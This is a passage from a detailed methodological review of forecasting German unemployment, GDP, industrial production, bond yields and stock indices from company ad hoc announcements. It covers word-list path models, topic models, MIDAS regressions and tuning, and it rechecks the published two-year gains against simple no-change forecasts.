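where ψ_i is the effect of category i. Feuerriegel and Gordon use six of the Loughran–McDonald categories: positive, negative, uncertainty, legal, strong modal and tentative (weak modal). The categories can overlap. All the tentative words are also uncertainty words, and 132 of the 2,362 entries belong to more than one category.

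The forecaster cannot solve directly for the word weights and the category scores, because each depends on the other. Feuerriegel and Gordon therefore use an iterative method from the social sciences:

1. Subtract the averages from the word columns and the indicator.
2. Give every word the same starting weight, for example 1.
3. Compute the category scores from the current weights.
4. Approximate each score from the variables to which the model links it.
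5. Compute new word weights from the relation between each word and that approximation.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the weights stop changing.
7. Regress the indicator on the final scores to obtain the ψ coefficients.

Because each category here is linked only to the indicator, the common version of the algorithm gives each word a weight roughly proportional to its covariance with the indicator.

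Feuerriegel and Gordon change the last step. In most social-science uses of path models, the categories stand for distinct ideas. Here they are closely related, since a month with many negative words usually has few positive ones, and ordinary regression gives unstable coefficients when predictors move together. They therefore add the elastic-net penalty and minimize

Σ [Y − ψ_0 − Σ ψ_i·z_i]² + α1·Σ |ψ_i| + α2·Σ ψ_i²

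With only the α1 penalty, some ψ coefficients can become exactly zero, which removes whole categories from the forecast.

The semantic path model resembles partial least squares, which also forms weighted sums of words and uses the indicator to set the weights. In partial least squares, however, every word can enter every sum, tuning sets the number of sums, and the sums have no names. In the semantic path model, the word lists determine in advance which words enter each sum, how many sums there are, and what each is called.

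The penalty applies only to the six category coefficients. The algorithm still estimates the many word weights without a penalty from the same few observations, so much of the overfitting problem remains in the first stage. The word lists help mainly by excluding words that belong to no category.

The forecast is a sum, so a manager can see how much each word category adds to it. Suppose ψ_0 is 5.0, the negative category has a score of 1.5 and a coefficient of 0.4, and the positive category has a score of −0.5 and a coefficient of −0.2. The unemployment forecast is then 5.0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 5.7 percent, and negative language accounts for 0.6 points of it. Feuerriegel and Gordon plot these contributions over time for forecasts one year ahead. Negative words contributed to the forecasts of unemployment and inflation, and positive words mattered most for GDP. Modal words contributed little to any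 forecast, and the indicator's own past value was a strong predictor for everything except business confidence.

The category names can be misleading. The lists determine which words can enter the "negative" category, but the weights come from the data and can be below zero. If "loss" happened to become rarer while unemployment was rising, a higher count of "loss" could lower the "negative" score. A reader should therefore look at the word weights as well as the category contributions. Feuerriegel and Gordon also feed the category scores into other models, including a neural network, which is more flexible but doesn't produce its forecast as a simple sum.

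### Topic models

Word lists need someone to choose the categories beforehand. A topic model finds groups of words by itself, from the way they occur together in articles. The most common one is latent Dirichlet allocation, usually shortened to LDA. It treats a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word, and an article as a mixture of topics. The probability that a given word in an article is "barrel" is then

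P(barrel) = Σ (share of topic k in the article) · (probability of "barrel" in topic k)

Suppose an article is 70 percent about the labor market and 30 percent about oil, and "barrel" makes up 2 percent of words about oil and 0.01 percent of words about the labor market. The probability that a given word in the article is "barrel" is then 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.0001, or about 0.6 percent. In practice only the words are known, so the algorithm searches for the topics and shares that make the observed articles most probable, given some assumptions about how evenly the shares are spread.

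Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2020), in *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*, applied LDA to 22.5 million articles from the Dow Jones Newswires archive, which contain over 1.5 million different terms. They reduced the text to 80 topics, computed each topic's share of each day's news, and averaged the daily shares by month. The researcher chooses the number of topics and uses judgment to name each one, for example "health care" or "bond market", after looking at its most probable words.

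A topic share measures how much of the news is about a subject, not whether that news is good. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) fits 20 topics to Canadian news about monetary policy, and one of them includes the stems "price", "higher", "rise" and "increas" along with "lower", "fall" and "declin". That topic could have the same share in a month of falling prices as in a month of rising ones. The shares also add up to one, so if a war or an epidemic fills the newspapers, the share of housing news falls even when there are as many articles about housing as before.

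Hindsight can also enter through the topics. A model fitted to all articles up to 2020 will probably have a topic for financial crises, partly because of what happened in 2008. Ellingsen and colleagues avoid this by fitting the topics only to news from 1985 to 1995 and using them to classify all later articles. The drawback is that articles on new subjects have to fit into old topics.

Their topic series are less persistent than standard economic indicators and have more extreme values. Based on the earlier calculation of how predictability fades, most of them therefore look better suited to forecasting a few months ahead than two years ahead.

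### Daily text and quarterly figures

GDP comes out once a quarter, while news arrives every day. Averaging the news over the quarter is simple, but gives a report from the first week as much weight as one from the last. Mixed-data sampling regression, or MIDAS, keeps the daily, weekly or monthly values as separate predictors of the quarterly figure. In its unrestricted form, with monthly text, the equation is

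Y(t+h) = a + b0·x(t) + b1·x(t−1/3) + b2·x(t−2/3) + ... + error

where t counts quarters, x(t) is the text measure for the latest month and x(t−1/3) is its value one month earlier.

This again produces too many columns. Ellingsen and colleagues use 80 topics with about six monthly values each, or roughly 500 columns. Their first fitting period, from 1985 to 1995, has only 44 quarters, so the ratio of columns to quarters is even worse than in the German study. They use the lasso, three principal components and random forests to handle the excess columns.

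With weekly data the forecaster can instead force the weights to follow a smooth curve. Isler uses a polynomial known as the Almon lag:

w(k) = θ0 + θ1·k + θ2·k² + θ3·k³

where w(k) is the weight on the tone of filings k weeks ago. Two conditions make the curve reach zero, and flatten out, at the oldest week. This leaves two free numbers in place of a separate weight for each of the 13 weeks in a quarter. One curve that meets both conditions is w(k) = (12 − k)². It gives the latest week 22 percent of the total weight and the latest four weeks 69 percent, whereas a plain average would give them 8 and 31 percent. The data determine the actual curve. Isler uses it to forecast the 5th percentile of US GDP growth one quarter ahead, a measure of how bad growth could plausibly get.

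A forecaster with many predictors can combine MIDAS with a penalty. *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting* (Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, 2020) uses a "sparse-group" lasso, which treats all past values of one predictor as a group and can drop the whole group. The paper finds that news text can be a useful addition to ordinary data for estimating US GDP growth in the current quarter. *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting* (Beyhum and Striaukas, 2023) adds common factors, similar to principal components, to a lasso of this kind. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the combination estimated US growth better than factors alone or the lasso alone.

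Both studies concern the current quarter, where the last few weeks of news can make a large difference. The gain from MIDAS is probably much smaller two years ahead. Whether companies turned gloomy in the first or the last month of a quarter should matter little for GDP eight quarters later, so averaging the news over the quarter should lose little information.

### Tuning without looking ahead

All these methods have settings the forecaster must choose, such as the penalties α1 and α2 or the number of components. Choosing the penalties that best fit past data would always lead to no penalty. The standard solution is cross-validation, in which the forecaster repeatedly leaves out part of the data, fits the model to the rest, and picks the setting that best predicts the parts left out. But if those parts are chosen at random, the model will sometimes use data from 2006 to predict 2003.

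Feuerriegel and Gordon choose their model's settings by rolling-origin tuning, which always scores the model on later data than it was fitted to. They divide the fitting period into ten consecutive blocks. They fit the model to block 1 and score it on block 2, then fit it to blocks 1 and 2 and score it on block 3, and so on up to block 10. They try every combination of settings on a standard grid, keep the one with the lowest error, and refit the model to the whole fitting period.

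With about 52 quarters for fitting, each block has about five, so the first fit has 536 word columns and about five observations, and the last fit has about 47 observations. The best penalty for five observations is usually far too strong for 52, so averaging over the blocks may select too strong a penalty.

Long horizons also create a risk of look-ahead bias, because each row of the table has two dates. The row for January 2007 in a 24-month forecast contains the words of January 2007 and the unemployment rate of January 2009. A forecaster working in February 2007 could not have used that row. To avoid the bias, the tester has to leave out the last 24 rows before each validation block and before the final test period. Feuerriegel and Gordon use only observations from before the validation block, but this is enough only if both the words and the unemployment figure date from before it.

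Leaving out these rows means the earliest fits have little or no data. Sixty percent of 260 monthly values is 156, so each of the ten blocks has about 16 months. With a 24-month gap, the first fit has no rows and the second has only about seven. The forecaster can begin tuning later or use fewer blocks, but either choice leaves fewer periods on which to compare settings.

After tuning, the forecaster can keep updating the model as new figures arrive. Ellingsen and colleagues re-estimate their equations at every forecast date from 1996 to 2020, using all the data published by then. Isler uses a moving window of the latest 80 quarters, which drops old data in case the relation between tone and growth has changed. Feuerriegel and Gordon's final fit uses data ending around 2008, when German unemployment had mostly been between 8 and 11 percent. They apply the resulting word weights to years in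 which it fell below 5 percent.

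## Backtests on German company announcements

Feuerriegel and Gordon tested these models on the German announcements against forecasts made from past values alone. In the abstract, which is the same in the 2018 preprint and the 2019 European Journal of Operational Research article, they claim "a considerable reduction in forecast errors". The preprint's tables support this claim for some indicators at some horizons, but the text models did worse than the forecasts from past values in most comparisons.

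### Data and set-up

The announcements come from the website of the EQS Group, the leading German publisher of these notices. Feuerriegel and Gordon give the total as 80,813, but their yearly counts add up to 78,299. The yearly counts in their companion study of stock indices, which uses the same collection, add up to 75,927. Nearly all of the gap between the two tables is in 2002, which has 7,351 announcements in the first table and 4,983 in the second. Feuerriegel and Gordon don't explain the difference.

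Euro-area GDP came from the European Central Bank, bond yields from Bloomberg and the other six series from the OECD. The data description doesn't mention real-time figures, so the forecasts were probably scored against revised ones. Most companies publish their announcements in both English and German. The main analysis uses the English versions, and a further check uses the German versions alone and both languages together.

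The models forecast the six monthly indicators 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead, and German and euro-area GDP 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 quarters ahead. The benchmarks are AR1, AR6 and random forests that use only past values. The text models use word counts (sometimes condensed into a few components), the semantic path model's categories, or "semantic features", which are the category scores fed into other learning methods.

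For each type of model, Feuerriegel and Gordon report only the version with the lowest RMSE in the test period, which a forecaster in 2008 could not have identified in advance. That version changes with the horizon. For unemployment, it is a semantic path model with one past value at 12 months ahead, and gradient boosting on word counts with no past values at 24 months. The benchmark is also the best of several, but it has far fewer candidates. If 63 equally good models had independent random errors, the best would typically score about 2.3 standard deviations better than the average by chance, compared with 0.8 for the best of three. The real models resemble one another, so the advantage is smaller than that, but it still favors the text models.

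### Results by horizon

The table gives the RMSE of the best benchmark and of the best text model on the English announcements. For GDP, the horizons are one, four and eight quarters, and the errors are in billions of euros.

| Indicator | 1 month: benchmark | 1 month: text | 12 months: benchmark | 12 months: text | 24 months: benchmark | 24 months: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.070 | 0.079 | 1.105 | 1.520 | 3.419 | 2.300 |
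| Inflation | 0.290 | 0.369 | 0.793 | 0.902 | 0.749 | 0.694 |
| Industrial production | 1.827 | 1.851 | 6.922 | 5.064 | 9.816 | 10.370 |
| Business confidence | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.955 | 0.847 | 1.023 | 1.146 |
| Consumer confidence | 0.085 | 0.089 | 1.206 | 1.061 | 1.396 | 1.375 |
| Ten-year bond yield | 0.266 | 0.392 | 1.723 | 2.144 | 2.207 | 2.121 |
| German GDP | 12.3 | 23.4 | 22.3 | 46.2 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
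| Euro-area GDP | 36.4 | 36.1 | 43.7 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 67.4 |

Including the horizons in between, there are 46 comparisons. The best text model had the lower error in 13, tied in one and had the higher error in 32. Seven of the 13 gains were significant at the 5 percent level in the Diebold–Mariano test.

The text models did best against the benchmark on industrial production. Their RMSE was 0.2 percent lower than the benchmark's three months ahead, 5 percent lower at six months, 15 percent lower at nine and 27 percent lower at twelve, but 6 percent higher at 24 months. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the announcements reflect managers' plans.

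Much of this gain may come from a single recession. Feuerriegel and Gordon also report each RMSE as a percentage of the indicator's range, so the range can be calculated. For industrial production it was about 28 index points in the tests up to nine months ahead, 25 points at 12 months and only 14 at 24 months. The index averaged 89.2 in 2009 and 109.8 in 2015, a difference of more than 14 points, so the 24-month test must start after the slump, while the 12-month test includes at least part of it. A model of past values will usually do badly when production collapses and then recovers. Scores for the years after 2010 alone would show how much of the 12-month gain came from the slump and recovery.

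The same caution applies to the two confidence indices, which were also volatile in 2008 and 2009. Text reduced the error for business confidence by 9 percent at nine months ahead and by 11 percent at 12 months, and for consumer confidence by 12 percent at 12 months. All three reductions are statistically significant. Feuerriegel and Gordon expected text to suit business confidence because the survey asks business leaders for their views, and companies express similar views in their announcements. Word lists helped a lot here. One month ahead, the semantic path model matched the benchmark's error of 0.057, while the best model using word counts had an error nearly five times as large, at 0.280.

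For unemployment, inflation and bond yields, the text models did worse than the benchmark at every horizon from one to 12 months and better at 24 months. The 24-month gain for inflation was 7 percent and could be due to chance (p = 0.093). The gain for bond yields was statistically significant but only 4 percent. At 12 months, the error for bond yields was 24 percent higher than the benchmark's.

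The text models' largest gain over the benchmark in the table is 33 percent, for unemployment at 24 months. From 12 to 24 months, their RMSE rose from 1.52 to 2.30 percentage points, while the benchmark's rose from 1.11 to 3.42. Unemployment varied by only about 2.8 points during the 24-month test, so the benchmark's typical error was larger than the whole range of outcomes, and the best text model's was 82 percent of it. A much simpler forecast might have beaten both.

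The text models failed most clearly on German GDP, with about twice the benchmark's error one and four quarters ahead and 71 percent more error eight quarters ahead. The semantic path model did worst, with an RMSE of 91.8 billion euros four quarters ahead. By comparison, quarterly GDP fell by only 25 billion euros between 2008 and 2009, the worst year in the data. For euro-area GDP, the text models were slightly better than the benchmark one and three quarters ahead, by margins that could easily be chance, and 40 percent worse eight quarters ahead.

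### Forecasting levels and forecasting changes

Feuerriegel and Gordon's forecast setup explains some of the poor results at short horizons. In a second experiment, they had the models forecast the change from the current period to the next instead of the next period's level. These are the same task if the forecaster knows the latest value. When unemployment is 6.0 percent, a forecast of 6.1 percent and a forecast of a 0.1-point rise have the same error. The benchmark's RMSE is identical in the two experiments for every series except bond yields.

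For the models on word counts, the choice made a large difference:

| Series, one period ahead | Benchmark for the change | Word counts, forecasting the level | Word counts, forecasting the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German GDP, billion euros | 12.3 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| Unemployment rate, points | 0.070 | 0.236 | 0.070 |
| Inflation, points | 0.290 | 0.370 | 0.282 |
| Industrial production index | 1.827 | 2.045 | 1.812 |
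| Ten-year bond yield, points | 0.230 | 0.434 | 0.209 |

A model that forecasts the level must first reproduce the latest value, which the penalty on large coefficients probably makes difficult. When it forecasts the change, it can start from zero and use the words only to adjust from there. This suggests that the announcements contain a little more information about the next month or quarter than the results for levels imply.

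The gains are mostly small, however. Counting all types of text model, text beat the benchmark at forecasting changes in six of the eight series, but the improvement was statistically significant for only two. Semantic features reduced the error for unemployment from 0.070 to 0.062 (p = 0.009), and word counts reduced the error for bond yields from 0.230 to 0.209 (p = 0.004). The improvement for German GDP was larger, at 19 percent, but not significant (p = 0.136) because the test period contains few quarters. Text made the forecasts of changes worse for both confidence indices.

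Feuerriegel and Gordon forecast changes only one period ahead. Their tables omit changes over 12 or 24 months, where the choice between levels and changes matters even more.

### How the authors interpret the results

Feuerriegel and Gordon conclude that the benchmarks tend to be better for "consumer-centered variables" such as unemployment and inflation at short and medium horizons, and that news is most useful for industrial production and the confidence indices. Their tables support this. Feuerriegel and Gordon attribute the pattern to the source of the text, since companies write about their own current health and expectations, which have more to do with output than with consumer prices.

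They also conclude that text models tend to do better than the benchmarks in the long term. This is harder to accept because, two years ahead, the best English-language text model had a lower error for four of the eight series, and the difference is statistically significant only for unemployment and bond yields. It had a higher error for industrial production, business confidence and both GDP series.

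The study describes two results more favorably than its tables support. Its discussion of inflation gives a lowest RMSE of 0.209 for the change one month ahead and calls the result statistically significant, but that number is for bond yields. The table gives 0.282 for inflation, with a p-value of 0.175. Feuerriegel and Gordon also write that the text models were significantly more accurate for industrial production from three to 12 months ahead, but the three-month improvement is from 3.505 to 3.497, with a p-value of 0.439.

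They recommend the method to managers and governments as a cheap alternative to expert forecasts, especially for small companies and for countries where such forecasts are scarce. But their tables compare it only with models based on past values, so they don't show how it would do against professional forecasters. Experts are presumably harder to beat than an AR6 model when they know that a recession has started.

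### What the word categories contributed

Feuerriegel and Gordon plot the one-year-ahead forecasts broken down by word category, using a semantic path model with one past value. Negative words affected the forecasts of unemployment, inflation, industrial production, consumer confidence and bond yields. Positive words also had some effect on the last three, though less than on GDP. Uncertainty words affected the forecasts of inflation, bond yields and the two confidence indices, and legal words affected those of industrial production and the confidence indices.

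The study suggests plausible reasons for some of these patterns but doesn't test them. One is that consumers, companies and investors all dislike uncertainty. Another is that companies in legal trouble might cut output and investment, which would hurt their suppliers and customers.

The contributions describe how the model arrived at its forecast, and for several indicators that forecast was poor. The model behind the unemployment plot, which used negative words, had an RMSE of 1.520 at 12 months. That is 38 percent higher than the 1.105 for AR1, which ignored the announcements. Positive words had their strongest effect on the GDP forecasts, which did even worse against the benchmark. Four quarters ahead, the best semantic path model had about four times the benchmark's error for German GDP. The large contribution from positive words may be part of the reason.

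The plots for the confidence indices are more informative because the semantic path model beat the benchmark for these indices one year ahead, with an RMSE of 0.847 against 0.955 for business confidence and 1.074 against 1.206 for consumer confidence. However, those versions of the model used six past values, while the plots show the version with one. If uncertainty and legal words also contribute in the better versions, they would be the most promising categories for further tests.

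### English and German announcements

The results depend a good deal on the language of the announcements. For industrial production 24 months ahead, the best model on English word counts had an RMSE of 10.370, worse than the benchmark's 9.816. With the German announcements the RMSE fell to 5.557, which is 43 percent better than the benchmark. The table gives the better result of two alternatives, German only or both languages together:

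| Series | Horizon | Benchmark | English word counts | Other languages | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 12 months | 6.922 | 5.064 | 4.254 | German |
| Industrial production | 24 months | 9.816 | 10.370 | 5.557 | German |
| Ten-year bond yield | 24 months | 2.207 | 2.121 | 1.788 | Both |
| Inflation | 24 months | 0.749 | 0.694 | 0.631 | German |
| Unemployment | 24 months | 3.419 | 2.300 | 2.508 | Both |
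| German GDP | 8 quarters | 30.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 | German |

Feuerriegel and Gordon find no clear evidence that one language is consistently better, and suggest that this is because most companies publish in both. But if the English and German announcements contain the same news, a model that picks up a real signal about German factories should perform similarly in both languages. Instead, the error for industrial production nearly halves when the model switches from one to the other.

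The German and English results may differ because foreign companies listed in Germany may publish only in English, and some small German companies only in German, so the German collection could describe the domestic economy better. The two languages also produce different tables of words. German writes compounds as single words, so "order backlog" takes two columns in the English table and one in the German. The rule that drops words missing from more than a tenth of the periods will then keep different subjects in each language. The difference could also be due to chance, because a model with hundreds of word columns can fit the same period in many ways, each giving a different forecast. Whichever explanation is right, the same forecast went from slightly worse than the benchmark to 43 percent better, which suggests that the 24-month results are fragile.

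Changing how the text was cleaned had less effect. Using lemmatization instead of stemming raised the 24-month error for unemployment from 2.300 to 2.375 and for industrial production from 10.370 to 10.415. It lowered the error for inflation from 0.694 to 0.621, making an uncertain gain statistically significant (p = 0.005).

### The companion study of stock indices

Feuerriegel and Gordon used the same approach to forecast three stock indices: the DAX, which then covered 30 large German companies; the CDAX, which covers several hundred; and the STOXX Europe 600. They used 75,927 announcements and the same 60/40 split. The models forecast the level of the index, except at one month ahead, when they forecast the change. The range of benchmarks was broader than in the macroeconomic study and included the lasso, ridge regression and gradient boosting on past values.

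The table shows the RMSE in index points. The last column gives the lowest error at 24 months after Feuerriegel and Gordon changed the language of the announcements.

| Index | 1 month: benchmark | 1 month: text | 12 months: benchmark | 12 months: text | 24 months: benchmark | 24 months: text | 24 months: text, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAX | 429.7 | 409.7 | 2,232.5 | 2,241.0 | 3,700.6 | 3,089.6 | 2,977.5 |
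| CDAX | 36.9 | 35.3 | 204.3 | 205.1 | 339.5 | 284.0 | 273.4 |
| STOXX Europe 600 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 56.3 | 50.6 | 36.2 |

For all three indices, as for unemployment, no text model beat the benchmark 12 months ahead, but all of them did at 24 months. The headline result for the DAX is a 19.5 percent lower RMSE, compared with 16.5 percent using the default announcements. The study's table lists the 19.5 percent figure under the German announcements, while its prose gives it as the result for both languages together. Language matters most for the STOXX Europe 600, where the gain rises from 10 to 36 percent when the model uses German text. It is strange that German-language notices should be so much better at forecasting an index of companies from all over Europe.

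The 12-month figures for the DAX and CDAX in the table come from models that use only tone scores, which came within half a percent of the benchmark. The models that used all the words were 11 percent worse for the DAX and 16 percent worse for the CDAX. At 24 months, the models that used all the words did better. Tone alone reduced the DAX error by 7 percent, less than half the reduction from the full set of words.

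Feuerriegel and Gordon repeated the test with weekly data, which gives 1,087 observations instead of 260. The gain from word counts for the DAX fell from 16.5 to 7 percent, although the larger sample should have helped the models find any real information in the announcements about share prices two years ahead. Condensing the words into components beforehand raised the gain to 12 percent. One year ahead, the text models again did worse than the benchmark.

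Another test used only announcements from the 25 largest companies by market value, on the theory that these companies move the indices most. This made little difference. Several results exactly match those from other tests. For example, the RMSE for the DAX one month ahead is 409.662 with and without the filter. Different texts are unlikely to produce the same error to six digits, so these entries may be copying mistakes.

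Feuerriegel and Gordon also measure how much each predictor matters to the one-month DAX forecast. They score a predictor by the change in RMSE when they add or remove it, and a score of 1 means it makes no difference. The words average 1.001, with a standard deviation of 0.017, while past values of the index score up to 1.451. Any signal in the words is therefore spread thinly over many of them, which makes it hard to separate from noise with a few hundred observations.

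Feuerriegel and Gordon attribute the long-term gains to new information reaching the market, and expect them to last because they don't depend on a pricing error that traders could remove. The timing of the gains doesn't fit this explanation well. Share prices react to ad hoc announcements within days or weeks, so new information should improve forecasts at short horizons as well as long ones. News that helps predict the DAX two years ahead would probably also help predict it one year ahead.

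The stock-index results are not independent support for the macroeconomic ones, because both studies use nearly the same announcements, the same years and many of the same models. Both tests run from around the financial crisis to 2016. German unemployment fell and share prices rose over most of that time, so a model that happened to capture a trend would do well in both.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the macroeconomic backtest, either on German announcements after 2016 or on another country's company filings, though other researchers have extended parts of the approach. A repeat on later data would be valuable because the pandemic, the 2022 energy crisis and the return of high inflation would test word weights fitted to the years before 2008.

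Scherrmann (2023), in *Multi-Label Topic Model for Financial Textual Data*, labeled 3,044 German ad hoc announcements by hand with 20 economic topics and trained a model to assign the topics automatically. An announcement can have several topics. The best model achieved an F1 score above 85 percent, averaged over the topics. F1 combines the share of assigned topics that are correct with the share of correct topics that the model finds. Scherrmann does not forecast the economy, but a forecaster could use the labels to separate, for example, earnings notices from notices about board changes, which the German backtest combined in one word count. The forecaster could then test whether the 12-month gain for industrial production comes from announcements related to production.

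In *Nowcasting German GDP with Text Data*, Okuneva, Hauber and colleagues use 12.4 million newspaper articles from 1991 to 2018, rather than company announcements, to improve short-term forecasts of German GDP growth. A neural network, trained on articles that people had already rated, scores each article as good or bad news for the business cycle. These scores determine whether each day's topic shares get a plus or minus sign, so that articles about falling exports count differently from articles about rising ones. The researchers use ten of these signed topics in their forecasts. They forecast GDP growth, whereas Feuerriegel and Gordon forecast the level of GDP. Because the newspaper study covers only a short horizon, it gives no evidence about forecasts two years ahead.

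## Checking the two-year gains against simpler forecasts

Neither German study compares its 24-month forecasts with the no-change forecast, which is an odd omission for unemployment, bond yields and share prices because they tend to stay fairly close to their latest value. The yearly averages that Feuerriegel and Gordon print allow a rough comparison. All the results for simple forecasts below are calculated from those averages and do not appear in either study.

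### No change in unemployment

The comparison should cover the same years as the published test. Feuerriegel and Gordon don't report those years, but the dates can be estimated from the unemployment ranges implied by their errors, which are about 2.8 points in the 24-month test and 3.7 points in the 12-month test. Unemployment averaged 7.85 percent in 2009, 7.07 percent in 2010 and 4.31 percent in early 2016. So the 24-month outcomes probably run from about mid-2010 to April 2016, with the earliest forecasts made in mid-2008.

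Now take each year's average as the forecast for two years later:

| Forecast year | Latest average, % | Outcome year | Outcome, % | Miss, points | Squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7.85 | 2011 | 5.91 | 1.94 | 3.76 |
| 2010 | 7.07 | 2012 | 5.46 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| 2011 | 5.91 | 2013 | 5.31 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 2012 | 5.46 | 2014 | 5.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 2013 | 5.31 | 2015 | 4.69 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

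The squared errors average 1.45, so the RMSE is 1.21 points. The best published benchmark has an RMSE of 3.42. The best text model has an RMSE of 2.30, which is larger than any single error in the table.

The table leaves out the forecast made in 2008 because the printed unemployment rate for that year, 2.66 percent, is almost certainly a misprint. The same column gives 60.6 percent for late 1996. The OECD's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, which appear to contain a later version of the same series, put the 2008 average at 7.43 percent. Using 2.66 would add an error of 4.41 points and raise the RMSE to 2.11, still below the text model's. With the OECD figures throughout, the RMSE is 1.13 for the same five years and 1.05 with 2010 and 2016 added.

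Yearly averages smooth out monthly movements, so the RMSE would be somewhat higher than 1.21 if calculated on monthly data, but it could hardly reach 2.30. For that, the monthly errors would have to scatter around the yearly ones by almost 2 points, and a one-month forecast of German unemployment from past values is typically off by only 0.07.

### The other series

The same calculation can be done for the other indicators and for the stock indices, whose yearly averages Feuerriegel and Gordon report in the companion study. The table adds two other forecasts that a forecaster could have made in 2009: the average for 1997 to 2007, and the latest value plus the average two-year change over that period, which allows for a trend. The text column gives the lowest error from any version of the text models, whatever the language or cleaning method, so the comparison favors them.

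| Series, 24 months ahead | Published benchmark | Best text version | Historical mean | No change | Latest value plus average past change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, points | 3.42 | 2.30 | 4.11 | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| Ten-year bond yield, points | 2.21 | 1.79 | 3.05 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| DAX | 3,701 | 2,978 | 3,766 | 2,021 | 1,543 |
| CDAX | 339 | 273 | 353 | 188 | 143 |
| STOXX Europe 600 | 56.3 | 36.2 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 35.5 |
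| Inflation, points | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Industrial production | 9.82 | 5.56 | 17.6 | 9.18 | 6.93 |

For unemployment, bond yields and the two German stock indices, the series for which the studies report their clearest 24-month gains, the no-change forecast beats every text model by a wide margin. For the STOXX Europe 600, the no-change forecast does about as well as the published benchmark. Adding the average past change lowers its error to 35.5, slightly below the best text model's 36.2. So even after the large improvement from switching to German-language announcements, the text model only matches a forecast that doesn't use announcements.

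The numbers depend on the years included. With outcomes for 2010 and early 2016 added, the no-change error is about 1,700 for the DAX and 1.00 for bonds. Share prices also move a lot within a year, which the averages don't show. But those movements would have to add an error of almost 2,200 points to the no-change DAX forecast for it to do as badly as the best text model.

For inflation, the text models easily beat the no-change forecast, which does poorly because inflation tends to return to its average. They also have a slightly lower error than the historical mean. For industrial production, the German-language announcements still give the lowest error in the table.

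The simple forecast used as a benchmark for each series must be chosen using only what a forecaster knew beforehand, because picking whichever did best would bias the comparison against the text-based forecasts. For bond yields and share prices, a no-change forecast was the obvious choice in 2008. It was at least a natural choice for unemployment, since the rate moves so little from month to month. For inflation, the case for the historical mean was stronger.

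### Why the published benchmark did so badly

The benchmark's errors were so large that many of its forecasts must have been outside the range of actual values. This is probably because Feuerriegel and Gordon seem to have fitted the AR1 model only once, on data ending around 2008. Unemployment had averaged 9.4 percent between 1997 and 2007.

Fitting an AR1 model to the yearly averages shows what this does. There are nine pairs of years two years apart, from 1997 and 1999 to 2005 and 2007, and the regression gives

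Y(t+2) = 8.63 + 0.07·Y(t)

The coefficient on the latest value is close to zero because unemployment fell, rose and fell again over these years, so its level in one year was a poor guide to its level two years later. The equation therefore forecasts about 9 percent regardless of the latest figure. In 2013, when unemployment was 5.31 percent, it would have forecast 9.01 percent for 2015, but the actual figure was 4.69 percent. Over the five outcome years the equation has an RMSE of 3.81, fairly close to the published 3.42.

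This explanation is inferred from the described method, since neither study reports its coefficients, but the stock-index results are consistent with it. The published DAX benchmark, also an AR1 model, has an error of 3,701, close to the 3,766 error of a forecast that the index would return to its 1997–2007 average.

The text models probably did better mainly because their forecasts were lower. Measured against yearly average unemployment, a constant forecast of 8.7 percent would have had about the same RMSE as the benchmark, and a constant forecast of 7.55 percent would have matched the best text model. Both figures are above the average for every year in the test. The best text model included no past values of unemployment, so the news text was its only source of information about the rate's fall to 5 percent.

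The model may have forecast unemployment of about 7.5 percent because it learned to recognize recent vocabulary. Announcements from 2010 to 2014 presumably resembled those of 2007 more than those of 1999, and the last announcements in the fitting period coincided with the lowest unemployment. A model could then do better than the benchmark by detecting roughly what year an announcement came from.

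The text model's results may also reflect some look-ahead bias. If the fitting period included every announcement up to mid-2008, its last 24 rows would pair those announcements with unemployment between mid-2008 and mid-2010, which nobody knew in mid-2008. Unemployment in those two years was between 7 and 8 percent, about where the text model's typical forecast seems to have been. Feuerriegel and Gordon write in the stock-index study that they designed their implementation to avoid look-ahead bias, but neither study mentions dropping these rows.

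### Levels, changes and apparent gains

The benchmark's failure would matter less if the models had forecast the change in unemployment over two years. In the yearly reconstruction, the benchmark's average miss is 3.80 points and its RMSE is 3.81, so a constant overestimate accounts for about 99 percent of the mean squared error. Lowering all the forecasts would therefore look like a large gain in accuracy. Lowering the forecast from 8.7 to 7.55 percent on every date cuts the error by a third, without any information about when unemployment would fall or by how much.

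A model that predicts the change in unemployment can gain little, if anything, in this way. It starts from the latest value, 5.31 percent for the 2013 forecast, so the words help only if they predict the change from there. In the yearly data between 1997 and 2007, unemployment fell by an average of only 0.03 points over two years. A benchmark that forecasts this average change is therefore almost identical to the no-change forecast, and its RMSE is 1.18.

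Feuerriegel and Gordon say they forecast levels because practitioners want forecasts on a familiar scale. That is a reasonable goal, but a forecaster can also meet it by fitting the model to the change and adding the latest value before reporting the result. In the stock-index study, Feuerriegel and Gordon switched to changes for the one-month forecasts because changes seemed better at identifying turning points. They kept levels for 12 and 24 months, where a drifting average harms forecasts far more.

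Forecasting levels can also hurt the text models. For German GDP eight quarters ahead, the best English-language text model had an error of 52.1 billion euros, compared with 30.4 billion for the benchmark. Adding the average two-year increase from 1997 to 2007 to the latest yearly average gives an error of about 23 billion. GDP grows most years, so a model that has to estimate its level from word counts is at a serious disadvantage. The failure on GDP is therefore no better evidence of what the announcements contain than the success on unemployment.

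### Choosing the winner on the test data

Both studies tuned each model's settings on the fitting period, which is correct. They then picked the best text model and the best benchmark by their errors in the test period, choosing from far more text models than benchmarks.

Among the models that use English word counts, a different one performs best at 24 months for each of the six monthly indicators. For example, ridge regression is best for industrial production, and an elastic net on principal components is best for bond yields. For unemployment, just switching from stemming to lemmatization changes the best model from gradient boosting to an elastic net.

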